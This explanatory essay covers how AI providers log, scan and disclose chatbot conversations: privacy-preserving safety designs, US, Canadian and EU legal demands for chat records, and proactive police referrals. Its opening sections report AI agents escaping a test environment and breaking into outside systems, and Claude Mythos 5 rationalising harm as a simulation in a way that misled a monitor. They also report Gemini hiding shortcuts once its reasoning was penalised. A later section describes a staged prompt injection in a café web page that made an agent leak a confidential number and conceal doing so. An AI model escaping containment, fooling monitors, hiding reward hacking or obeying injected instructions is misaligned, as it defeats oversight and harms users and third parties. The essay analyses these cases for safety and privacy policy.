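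None of this involved searching customers' chats, and the July tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to customer data. The incidents therefore strongly support keeping and reading the logs of a provider's own agents, but they give much less reason to read Maria's conversation about epilepsy.

OpenAI's experience suggests what happens when nobody reads such logs in time. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment.

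Other reported incidents affected organisations with no connection to AI testing. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, cites press reports that agents entered an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also cites reports that companies were investigating thousands of events in which models acted without human intervention. These are allegations by parties who want a court to restrict AI development, and the number of events under investigation doesn't show how many were confirmed break-ins.

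### What a log cannot show

A reviewer can't tell from a log whether what somebody typed was true. The spies who told Claude they were security testers left a record that looked much like a real tester's. A reviewer also can't see what Maria did after typing her remark.

An agent's written reasoning raises a similar problem. During its attack, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic concluded that the model believed this, but it has since withdrawn that conclusion. Its researchers reran the model from points partway through the transcript, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model admitted more often that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers now think its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

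That reasoning can mislead software too. Anthropic tested a Claude model as a monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions because Mythos 5's references to a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no one was being harmed. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor did catch the unreleased research model's incident, but probably only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. A provider may therefore need to run its monitors both with and without the reasoning.

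Training can make the written reasoning even less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

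Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The result also means that a drop in how often a model's reasoning admits to shortcuts is poor evidence of better behaviour. A reviewer has to compare the reasoning with what the agent did, such as the commands it ran and the files it changed, which is possible only if the provider also kept records of those actions.

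## Checking conversations without letting provider staff read them

Software could do much of the checking that now exposes Maria's epilepsy to a human reviewer, and several companies are trying to keep their own staff from reading conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have designed systems that let business customers keep the logs themselves. Meta runs a version of its WhatsApp chatbot inside hardware whose contents Meta cannot read. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fourth design, CORDE, which seals data in similar hardware and releases it only after recording exactly what will be released. The designs differ in where the conversation is kept, who holds the encryption keys, what the provider learns and who investigates flagged conversations.

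### Leaving the logs with the customer

OpenAI already used software to check each request from its zero data retention (ZDR) customers separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which also compares related requests. The customer's prompts and the model's answers stay on servers the customer controls. OpenAI's software scans them for patterns, such as repeated attempts to get around safeguards, several accounts working together, or an agent that continues after its user told it to stop.

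If the software finds such a pattern, OpenAI receives an alert with a category and a severity but no content. OpenAI uses the alert to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and uses its own records to investigate. If the customer wants to appeal, it can send OpenAI the relevant text, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores the data on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.

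OpenAI was testing PSP with early customers in August and planned to start rolling it out in September. It published a white paper on September 22. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026) that by late November OpenAI was presenting PSP as one half of Private Intelligence, its privacy package for businesses.

Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) for customers who had objected to its 30-day retention rule. EFS scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. When it finds something, it creates a file called a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can collect from the company's cloud storage. Pogorelec reports that these files contain no prompts or responses, so the team has to open the company's own logs to see what somebody typed.

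EFS has been in public beta since November on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft to follow. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its systems. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay for their own storage. According to Anthropic, storing the data themselves, managing the keys and having only software review the traffic are separate options for customers. If a customer doesn't choose software-only review, Anthropic's reviewers can presumably still read its traffic.

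OpenAI always gets each flag's category and severity. Anthropic's announcement says flags go straight to the customer and doesn't mention a copy for Anthropic, though the company does keep the results of the classifiers that check individual requests.

Under both designs, the provider's software can still read conversations. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that "our employees can't see it" is a different promise from "our systems can't see it", because a scanner has to unlock the text to read it. Customers must trust that the scanner sends out only the alert and that the provider won't change the scanner without telling them. When the article appeared, before OpenAI's white paper and the EFS beta, neither company had published an independent audit or the criteria that trigger an alert.

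### Hardware that the provider cannot see into

Confidential computing reduces the need for that trust. Ordinary encryption protects a conversation in storage and over the internet, but a server normally has to decrypt the text before a model can work on it, and anyone with full control of the server can then read it. In confidential computing, the processor runs the program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, and the hardware blocks the rest of the machine from reading that area's memory. As *private ai clouds are the future of inference* explains, the aim is to keep out even a provider with root access, meaning full administrative control. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, now support this, so a large model can run inside the protected area.

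The user still needs to know what software is running in there. A procedure called remote attestation provides the proof:

1. The hardware computes a digest of the software and its settings, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
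4. If they match, the device opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area and sends the prompt.

A matching fingerprint shows which program is running, but not whether that program is harmless. It could be sending every prompt to the provider, so somebody has to read the code. *Is private inference real yet?*, a set of audits of companies that sell this kind of service, found that one group of models offered through RedPill ran on a development version of the software that let the operator log in remotely. The login was part of the software that the hardware had fingerprinted, so the attestation would have been valid even though the operator could get into the machine. At Tinfoil, another service, the auditor found that none of the settings the operator could change affected the path that prompts take.

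The large companies' systems can be harder to check. *OpenPcc* (2026) objects that Google's Private AI Compute is closed-source, with no copy of the program available to inspect, and that Anthropic's paper on the subject gives only a high-level overview. Updates add work, because each version has a new fingerprint and needs its own review. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work in this area, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges.

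Meta launched its WhatsApp mode on May 13, 2026. Sealed hardware processes the user's conversation with Meta AI so that Meta cannot read it. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* calls this the first mass-market example of confidentiality that a provider enforces by design instead of promising. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, may be an earlier example, since it already handles demanding Apple Intelligence tasks in a similar way. Meta's mode protects conversations like Maria's and makes most kinds of leak much harder, because Meta can't easily pass on, hand over or lose a conversation it cannot read. A copy on the user's phone would be as exposed as before.

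On November 25, OpenAI also began alpha testing Private Inference, the other half of Private Intelligence, with a small group of business customers. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), prompts and answers stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them. OpenAI has not published a price.

### A log of everything that leaves

Useful AI systems need to send some data out of sealed hardware. An agent has to search the web and call other services, and a provider may need some information to investigate a failure or suspected misuse. CORDE handles this with a rule called "confine or declare". A user's data stays inside by default. Before any of it goes to the provider or a third party, the system must record the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason in a log that the user can inspect. The rule also covers anything derived from the user's data,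 such as a summary or a search query.

The system uses two sealed environments, one to run the model and the agent and the other to keep the log. Before the agent sends anything, it submits a record to the log, and it sends only after the log confirms that the record is stored. Records are signed and numbered consecutively, so a user who retrieves them can detect a missing or altered entry. The system also ties the agent to one log, because otherwise a provider could write embarrassing records to one log and show the user another.

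Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the system on a staged attack with invented data. A user gave an agent a confidential reference number and told it not to send the number anywhere. Later the user asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address and not mention doing so, and the agent obeyed. Its answer gave only the opening hours, but the log contained the outgoing request with the number in it.

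The user then sent the provider a description of the incident that left out the number. At the provider's request, a second AI agent read the stored conversation inside the sealed hardware and reported that the web page had caused the leak. This report, which also left out the number, went into the log before the provider received it. CORDE had not prevented the leak, but the user could prove that it happened, and the provider learned the cause without learning the number.

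The log adds little delay. Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks with and without it, using AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated versions of services like Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 153.66 seconds without the log and 154.34 with it, an increase of 0.44%. The agent made about 18.5 calls to outside services per task, and each record took around 43 milliseconds. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched a record in the log.

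That figure excludes any delay the sealed hardware adds, because both versions ran in it. The agent completed only 13% of the tasks, with or without the log, and a better one might spend its time differently. Capacity could be a bigger constraint than delay. One log could store about 877 records a second, enough for roughly 7,300 such tasks at once, so a service with millions of users would need many logs.

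CORDE also requires users to trust the hardware and its manufacturer, the login system that identifies them, and whoever reviewed the code. The design doesn't cover attacks that infer data from timing or other physical traces, or what a recipient does with the data afterwards. Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider would snoop if nobody could notice, but would avoid anything that leaves evidence. A provider could, for instance, log a block of text that only it can decrypt. The log would show that data had left, but not what it contained, and CORDE relies on the provider's fear of later questions to deter this.

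Someone therefore has to read the log. Few people will check thousands of entries, but an outside auditor or the user's own software might. The log is also another record of any sensitive data that left the system, and anyone who can make Maria open it can read it too.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Where the conversation sits | Who holds the keys | What the provider learns | Who investigates a flag |
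|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Safety Processing | Customer's servers; a version on OpenAI's servers is in development | Customer | Category and severity | Customer, which may share content with OpenAI |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer's cloud account, if it chooses | Customer, if it chooses | Results of checks on single requests; no stated copy of the wider flags | Customer |
| Meta's WhatsApp mode | Sealed hardware during processing | Not Meta's staff | No content | Nobody at Meta can read the chat to investigate |
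| CORDE | Sealed hardware; stored histories are encrypted | The sealed log service | Only what the log records as sent to it | An AI agent inside the hardware, in the demonstration |

### When the customer is the attacker

Suppose a criminal group sets up a security consultancy and uses Claude to break into its supposed clients' networks. If EFS detects the pattern, it sends the Safety Case to the consultancy, which can ignore it. The hackers in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case used a similar cover story.

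Anthropic and OpenAI offer their systems only to eligible customers, which should exclude many sham companies. When misuse comes from a real company's account, the company is often a victim too. If someone has stolen its credentials, it wants to know and can cancel them faster than a provider could. The customer is also the best judge of whether an agent has overstepped, since it knows what it told the agent to do. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check individual requests.

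These replies don't fully address the risk that an eligible customer, or a dishonest member of its security team, could spread an attack over many harmless-looking requests. Anthropic cited this kind of attack to justify its 30-day rule. PSP protects against it better because OpenAI receives an alert that the customer cannot suppress. Anthropic could remove much of the risk by taking a copy of each flag's category and severity, which would reveal little about the customer's work.

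### Penalties based on an alert alone

An alert labelled "cyberattack, high severity" could describe a criminal or a company testing its own defences, and OpenAI's staff can't open the conversation to find out which. In the earlier example, only about one flag in twelve was correct even after a second filter, so a provider that suspended every flagged account would punish about eleven innocent customers for each guilty one. Scanners that analyse longer patterns may be more accurate, but nobody at the provider can check individual cases.

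OpenAI says a customer can share the relevant text when it appeals. A hospital might then have to disclose patients' records, which it adopted ZDR to avoid. The customer also chooses what to send, so a dishonest one can leave out the incriminating requests. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, sees verification as the hard part. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Gogia's view that zero retention moves forensic work to the customer without removing it. A bank with its own security department can probably do that work, but a six-person start-up may struggle.

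As a compromise, an AI agent like CORDE's investigator could read the flagged conversations inside sealed hardware and write a short report for both the provider and the customer. The report would give the provider more detail than a category label and let the customer see what it had to answer. But such an agent can be fooled, as Anthropic's monitor was when the attacking model talked about a simulation, so a person would still have to read some of the material before the provider imposed a serious penalty.

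Even bare alerts reveal information as they accumulate, which Shiina and colleagues describe as an open problem for PSP. If each alert gave one of eight categories and one of four severities, it could take 32 values and carry at most five bits. A thousand alerts could then carry 5,000 bits, or about 100 words of ordinary text. A provider would have to rig its scanner to extract text that way. The more likely leak is a run of biology alerts from a drug company, which could reveal to the provider what the company is working on.

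### Harm that the provider cannot see

Meta's mode raises the opposite worry. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* acknowledges that a provider cannot step in to prevent harm if it cannot see the conversation. Critics of encrypted messaging have long made the same argument, but it is stronger here. Someone who receives a threatening message on an encrypted app can still show it to the police, whereas a chat with Meta AI includes no other person who could report it.

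A model inside sealed hardware can still refuse to explain how to make a weapon, and it can urge a suicidal user to call a crisis line. These responses help when the danger depends on the model's answers or when the user is open to persuasion, but not when a user has already decided to attack someone and is only talking about it.

Meta could add a scanner that releases an excerpt in an emergency, but then it could no longer promise that nobody can read the chat. Following CORDE's rule would also warn the man, because the log would show him that the system had reported him. Delaying his access to the log would avoid this, but until he could see it, he would have to trust the provider's account of what the system had released.

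No provider has published figures on how many attacks its reports to the police prevent, so it is hard to say how much safety the sealed mode gives up. Sealing every chat would lose whatever safety those reports provide, but it would give every user more privacy.

### Who gets the protection, and from whom

The two business systems don't cover most people who talk to a chatbot. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that data settings for ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans are unchanged. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June retention rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use Anthropic's Mythos-class models. Neither system therefore protects Maria's conversation about epilepsy, which she had on her personal account.

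OpenAI and Anthropic could not simply extend these systems to her. The systems rely on a customer with a security team to investigate flags, and on a personal account the customer and the suspect are the same person. Sealed hardware suits individuals better because it doesn't need an organisation between the user and the provider. Meta's mode shows that a company can offer it to ordinary users, and those users could check CORDE's log to see what a provider had taken.

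The business systems also change who can read employees' chats. If Maria's firm adopted EFS, her work chats would be stored in the firm's cloud account, under its keys and access rules. Anthropic's staff could not read a question she asked about epilepsy and night shifts, but the firm's security team could, and they might share an office with her manager. The change is smaller at the many firms that can already export work chats, but each Safety Case still gives the security team a new reason to open the logs. Maria may well prefer to have her chats read by a stranger at Anthropic than by a colleague who knows her name.

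## Answering police and government demands for logs

A government can compel a provider to hand over conversations that nobody at the company has read. Suppose somebody sets fire to the depot where Maria works, and detectives want her ChatGPT conversations after a colleague tells them about her quarrel with the manager. The records they can get depend mostly on which legal instrument they use, and in June 2026 the US Supreme Court changed part of the law governing those instruments.

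### From the demand to the disclosure

OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) and Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* describe broadly similar procedures. For Maria's chats, OpenAI would go through roughly these steps:

1. Identify the instrument and the officer. OpenAI takes demands through an online portal and requires a named contact. Hackers have posed as police to get customer data from technology companies, so this is more than a formality.
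2. Check the scope. The demand must unambiguously identify the account, list the records sought and give a time period.
3. Preserve the data. Detectives who don't yet have a warrant can ask OpenAI to keep a copy for 90 days, and can extend that by another 90.
4. Challenge or narrow the demand if it is defective. If the detectives want everything since Maria opened her account, OpenAI can ask why they need the years before the quarrel.
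5. Disclose only what the instrument specifies.
6. Notify Maria, before disclosure if possible. A court can forbid this, in which case OpenAI tells her once the ban expires. It may also withhold notice in an emergency.
7. Count the demand in the next transparency report.

A provider can stop some demands for data by objecting to them. Google objected that 3,000 warrants for location data, all signed by judges, were too broad, and police did not follow up on 2,500 of them, according to *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* (Lopez, 2026).

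Users have a harder time fighting these demands. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) describes a securities-fraud defendant who tried to block a warrant for his ChatGPT records because they would expose his defence strategy. In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to block it, leaving him to argue later that particular items were privileged.

### What each instrument can obtain

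| US instrument | Who approves it | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | The agency itself | Nothing yet; the provider keeps a copy |
| Subpoena | An agency, prosecutor or grand jury, usually without a judge | Name, contact and payment details, login times, IP addresses |
| Court order under section 2703(d) | A judge, on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an investigation | Other records about the account, but not prompts or outputs under OpenAI's policy |
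| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause | Prompts, outputs and files, as well as account records |
| National security letter | The FBI | Limited information about a user's identity |
| Demand under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Usually a special court, which approves either the individual order or the wider programme | Content and account records |
| Emergency request | The provider decides | Data the provider believes it must disclose to prevent death or serious injury |

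The table depends on the distinction between content and other data, which is less clear for a chatbot than for email. US law defines content as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A title like "Epilepsy and night shifts" surely qualifies, and a safety score that rates a chat as violent arguably does too, because it reveals what the chat was about. A provider that classified titles or scores as account records could end up giving detectives the gist of Maria's conversation in response to a subpoena.

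### Does the Stored Communications Act cover a chatbot?

Most of these rules come from the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It applies to electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and to remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. The Act generally bars both from volunteering customers' content to the government and sets out what the government needs in order to compel disclosure.

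The Stored Communications Act, as written, lets the government compel companies to hand over some content without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that part of the Act unconstitutional for email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), and technology companies now commonly insist on a warrant. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) argues that Congress should replace the old exceptions with a single warrant rule.

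Congress wrote the Act with people in mind who write to each other through a company. Maria was writing to the company's own software, so one could argue that no communication took place because nobody was at the other end. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, answers that courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though a computer replies there too. Pell and Salgado reach the same conclusion from the Act's legislative history.

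A stronger objection is that OpenAI is the intended recipient of Maria's messages, and the Act allows an intended recipient to consent to disclosure. The reply is that OpenAI processes data on her behalf, as a remote computing service does, and the Act expressly covers material a computer creates by processing what a customer sends. But this protection applies only if the provider isn't authorized to read the content for purposes other than storage and processing. A personal account whose chats OpenAI may use for training or advertising might therefore get less protection than a business account.

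Federal investigators have so far behaved as though the Act applies. An agent cited its provisions in an affidavit supporting a 2025 warrant to OpenAI, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from an email case. The FBI also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Speakers on a panel summarised by the law firm Perkins Coie thought many chatbots probably fall into both of the Act's categories.

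If they are wrong, the Act would not stop a provider from handing over Maria's chats after a phone call from a detective. The Fourth Amendment might not stop it either if the company acted voluntarily. Her remaining protection would be the company's own policy, which varies by provider. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent for content, while xAI, as Pfefferkorn points out, asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

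Even where the Act applies, its emergency exception allows, but does not require, a provider to disclose content if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI requires an officer who invokes the exception to explain why there is no time to get a warrant and how the data would avert the danger. Providers can also use the exception to report a user without being asked, which is a separate decision from answering a demand.

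### The third-party doctrine after Chatrie

For decades the government answered privacy claims over company records with the third-party doctrine, under which a person who voluntarily gives information to someone else takes the risk that it will reach the government. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. Applied literally to Maria, it would mean that she gave up her constitutional protection when she sent her messages.

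The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Without a warrant, police had obtained records of which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. The records revealed far more than bank slips did, and people can hardly avoid creating them because phones do so automatically.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court went further. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia after apparently talking on a mobile phone. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a place at a given time. The warrant covered a radius of 150 metres for one hour. Google searched more than 500 million accounts, found 19 in the area and eventually named three users. One was Okello Chatrie, and the other two, Lopez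 notes, apparently had nothing to do with the robbery.

On June 29, 2026, six of the nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location history. The majority rejected both arguments, saying that Fourth Amendment protection doesn't depend on how much the police obtain, and that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

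This reasoning suits chatbots well. The Court compared location history to a personal journal, and to the emails and documents that users regard as their own even when Google stores them. Maria's chat is at least as much like a journal. But the case was about location, so lower courts don't have to apply the comparison to chats. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal decision on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in chatbot histories. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* reads *Chatrie* as a modest extension of *Carpenter*.

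Suarez and Mieczkowski therefore advise lawyers to rely on *Warshak* for the protection of stored messages and on *Chatrie* to answer the claim that the user shared them. Together, the two rulings strongly support the argument that detectives need a warrant for Maria's prompts. The argument is weaker if she used an agent that passed her data through several outside services. The panel that Perkins Coie summarised warned that a court might find a user's expectation of privacy unreasonable when so many companies have access.

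*Chatrie* may also affect non-content records. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) suggests that a section 2703(d) order may no longer be enough to obtain some sensitive non-content data.

The Court sent the question of whether the geofence warrant was valid back to the appeals court, which has to consider whether each stage of the search had probable cause and a sufficiently specific description. Two justices would have ruled at once that the later stages failed. Lopez expects Chatrie's conviction to stand even if the appeals court finds the warrant invalid, because courts usually admit evidence that police obtained by relying on a warrant in good faith.

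### Reverse prompt warrants

A reverse prompt warrant orders an AI company to identify whoever typed a particular prompt into its chatbot. The first known example dates from September 2025. Homeland Security agents were trying to identify the administrator of child-abuse sites on the dark web and knew only a username. The administrator had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and had shared prompts and answers unrelated to the crimes, including a prompt asking what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

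The warrant ordered OpenAI to find the account using that prompt, its approximate date and ChatGPT's answers, and to provide the user's name, login details, IP addresses and other records. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, and the government arrested a suspect. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) considers the warrant properly limited because a second person was very unlikely to have entered the same prompt and received the same long answers.

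Few investigations will have such a distinctive clue. If the detectives in the depot fire had no suspect, they might ask OpenAI, under a warrant, to identify every account that mentioned the logistics firm in the two weeks before the fire. Suppose there were 600, belonging to drivers, job applicants, customers with missing parcels and Maria, who named her employer when she asked about epilepsy and night shifts. Even if the arsonist were among them, the other 599 people would be innocent. If there were only a one-in-five chance that the arsonist had mentioned the firm to ChatGPT, four out of five such warrants would identify only innocent people.

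A warrant for everyone who asked about a topic, such as how to start a fire without getting caught, would be worse because OpenAI would need software to classify each chat by its meaning. The software would make the same kind of mistakes as a misuse scanner, so the results would include crime writers, fire investigators and worried parents.

Courts disagree about similar warrants. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) sets out the main decisions:

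- In *United States v. Smith* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a geofence warrant was an unlawful general warrant because Google had to search all 592 million accounts with location history to find the few that matched.
- In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's supreme court upheld a warrant for people who had searched for the address of a house before a fatal arson. It produced five IP addresses. The court thought that the narrow search terms greatly reduced the intrusion.
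- In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, a Pennsylvania opinion found no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary web searches, because typing a query is a voluntary choice.

*Chatrie* makes the reasoning in *Kurtz* look weak, since nearly everything people do on a phone is voluntary in that sense. It doesn't settle the conflict between *Smith* and *Seymour*. Under *Smith*, even the Sherlock Holmes warrant is doubtful, because OpenAI presumably had to search a vast number of accounts to find the right one. Under *Seymour*, the test is how well the search terms narrow the results, so that warrant would pass easily, but the one for the logistics firm probably would not.

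The *Seymour* approach seems more workable, provided a judge knows how many accounts match before anyone learns whose they are. The court could order OpenAI to report only the number of accounts, then refuse to have them identified if there were 600. A stricter draft statute by law professor Paul Ohm would ban reverse searches by default and at first permit only geofence warrants, with a cap on how many people police could identify.

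Providers can also decide what data can be searched. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved location history onto users' devices, and it now says it can't answer such warrants. To make a similar change, OpenAI would have to give up its ability to search stored chats, which it also uses to detect misuse. OpenAI's policy requires demands to identify accounts unambiguously, which gives it grounds to refuse a broad reverse warrant, but a judge could still order it to comply.

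### How many demands providers receive

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for the first half of 2026. Earlier figures come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2025 and the equivalent report for late 2024. The numbers in brackets are requests that led to disclosure, which the 2026 totals don't include.

| Provider and period | Account records only | Content | Emergency |
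|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose about elevenfold in eighteen months, from 71 to 794, but is still very small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic also received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts.

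The late-2025 figures offer a rough check for dragnets. OpenAI disclosed content in response to 62 requests covering 84 accounts. If each request covered at least one account, no single request exposed the content of more than 23. The 146 disclosures of account records covered 307 accounts, so one of them could have identified up to 162 people. Nobody can repeat this calculation for 2026 until OpenAI publishes the number of accounts.

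National security demands are harder to track because the US government lets companies report them only in ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 in late 2025, and Anthropic between 0 and 99 in all of 2024. These figures exclude chats that police took from a suspect's phone.

### A strict warrant rule or faster access

EFF wants providers to insist on a warrant before handing over any chat. It compares a chat log to a handwritten diary and warns that people will stop asking how to get abortion pills or leave an abusive partner if police can easily read their questions. It also asks companies to fight bulk orders in court, notify users before complying, and publish how many demands they receive, with bulk orders counted separately. OpenAI and Anthropic already promise notice in most cases and publish total demands, but neither gives a figure for bulk orders.

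The argument for faster access is that some investigations can't wait, and others haven't yet produced probable cause. A kidnapper's chats might reveal where the victim is. A suspect might delete their chats while detectives are drafting an affidavit. Early in a case, police often have a suspicion that only the log could confirm.

Existing law deals with much of this. A preservation request stops the deletion, and a subpoena can identify the account holder. *Chatrie* did not change the rule that police may search without a warrant in a real emergency. A strict rule would therefore mainly hinder police when they have only a suspicion and nobody is in immediate danger. Without the rule, those are also the cases in which they would be most likely to read an innocent person's chats, as they would read Maria's if a colleague's gossip were enough, so the rule seems justified.

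That conclusion depends on the emergency route working. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of ten emergency requests in late 2025. It may have rejected nine weak requests, or been too cautious or too slow. OpenAI's report gives no reasons, so it's hard to judge whether the exception is adequate.

### Canada and the European Union

Canadian police normally need a production order from a judge or justice to obtain chats. They must show reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or will commit an offence and that the data will provide evidence of it, a test close to probable cause. Canada protects the user's identity more strongly than the United States does. The Supreme Court of Canada has rejected the idea that people lose their privacy by giving information to an internet company, and since 2024 police have generally needed judicial authorisation even to obtain an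 IP address. An officer can demand that a company preserve data without a judge's approval, but usually for only 21 days.

In the EU, OpenAI's Irish company provides the service. Under OpenAI's January 2026 policy, Irish police need an order authorised by a judge, and other countries' police must usually go through their governments. EU rules on electronic evidence that took effect in August 2026 offer a faster route by letting a court in one member state directly order a provider in another to produce content, generally within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. For content, the suspected offence must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

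These rules, like the American ones, leave room for dispute over which services they cover. They apply to services that let users communicate with each other, and to services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. A chatbot that saves every conversation plausibly belongs in the second group, but one that deletes each chat after answering might not.

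## Deciding whether to report a user to the police

A provider can also send a conversation to the police without being asked, which is called proactive referral. The emergency exception in US law allows this but does not require it. A provider may fail to prevent a murder if it doesn't report a user, but reporting may send armed officers to the home of someone who was only venting.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

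In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the victims were pupils at the town's secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026). OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT about eight months earlier without telling the police.

Owen and Hayes (2026) told two Canadian ministers in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI's software had flagged the shooter's chats several times in June 2025. About a dozen employees then reviewed the chats, which described scenarios involving gun violence. The Next Web (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the employees saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and that some recommended contacting Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders applied a higher threshold for reporting and only banned the account. The shooter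 opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed. The company found that account after her name became public and gave it to the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision not to report the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. In June 2025 the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". With advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, it had since made its criteria more flexible so that it could report users even if they had not discussed a target, a means or a time. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account.

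O'Leary dates the work with these experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably started loosening its criteria before the shooting. If so, it doesn't seem to have gone back to the accounts it had already banned. The minister soon asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). This could find other dangerous users, but it would also mean rereading the chats of people whom reviewers had already cleared.

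OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current procedure. Reviewers escalate the most serious flagged chats for a deeper investigation, which uses "structured criteria" to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police only if the risk of violence to others is imminent and credible, but it adds that a user who never mentions a target, means or timing may still present a "potential risk" of such violence. This could lower the threshold for reporting considerably, because many angry messages carry some potential risk.

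British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said it "looks like" OpenAI had an opportunity to prevent the killings, 620 CKRM reported. It may have, but a report in June 2025 would have prevented them only if the police had grounds to act and their action remained effective for eight months. It is clearer that detection worked, since the software found the chats and people read them. Those people disagreed about whether the evidence was strong enough to report.

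### The arrest in Florida

On September 26, 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), which is based partly on the arrest report, says that Anthropic's software flagged the messages and a team of people reviewed them and contacted law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident. She later said she uses AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff.

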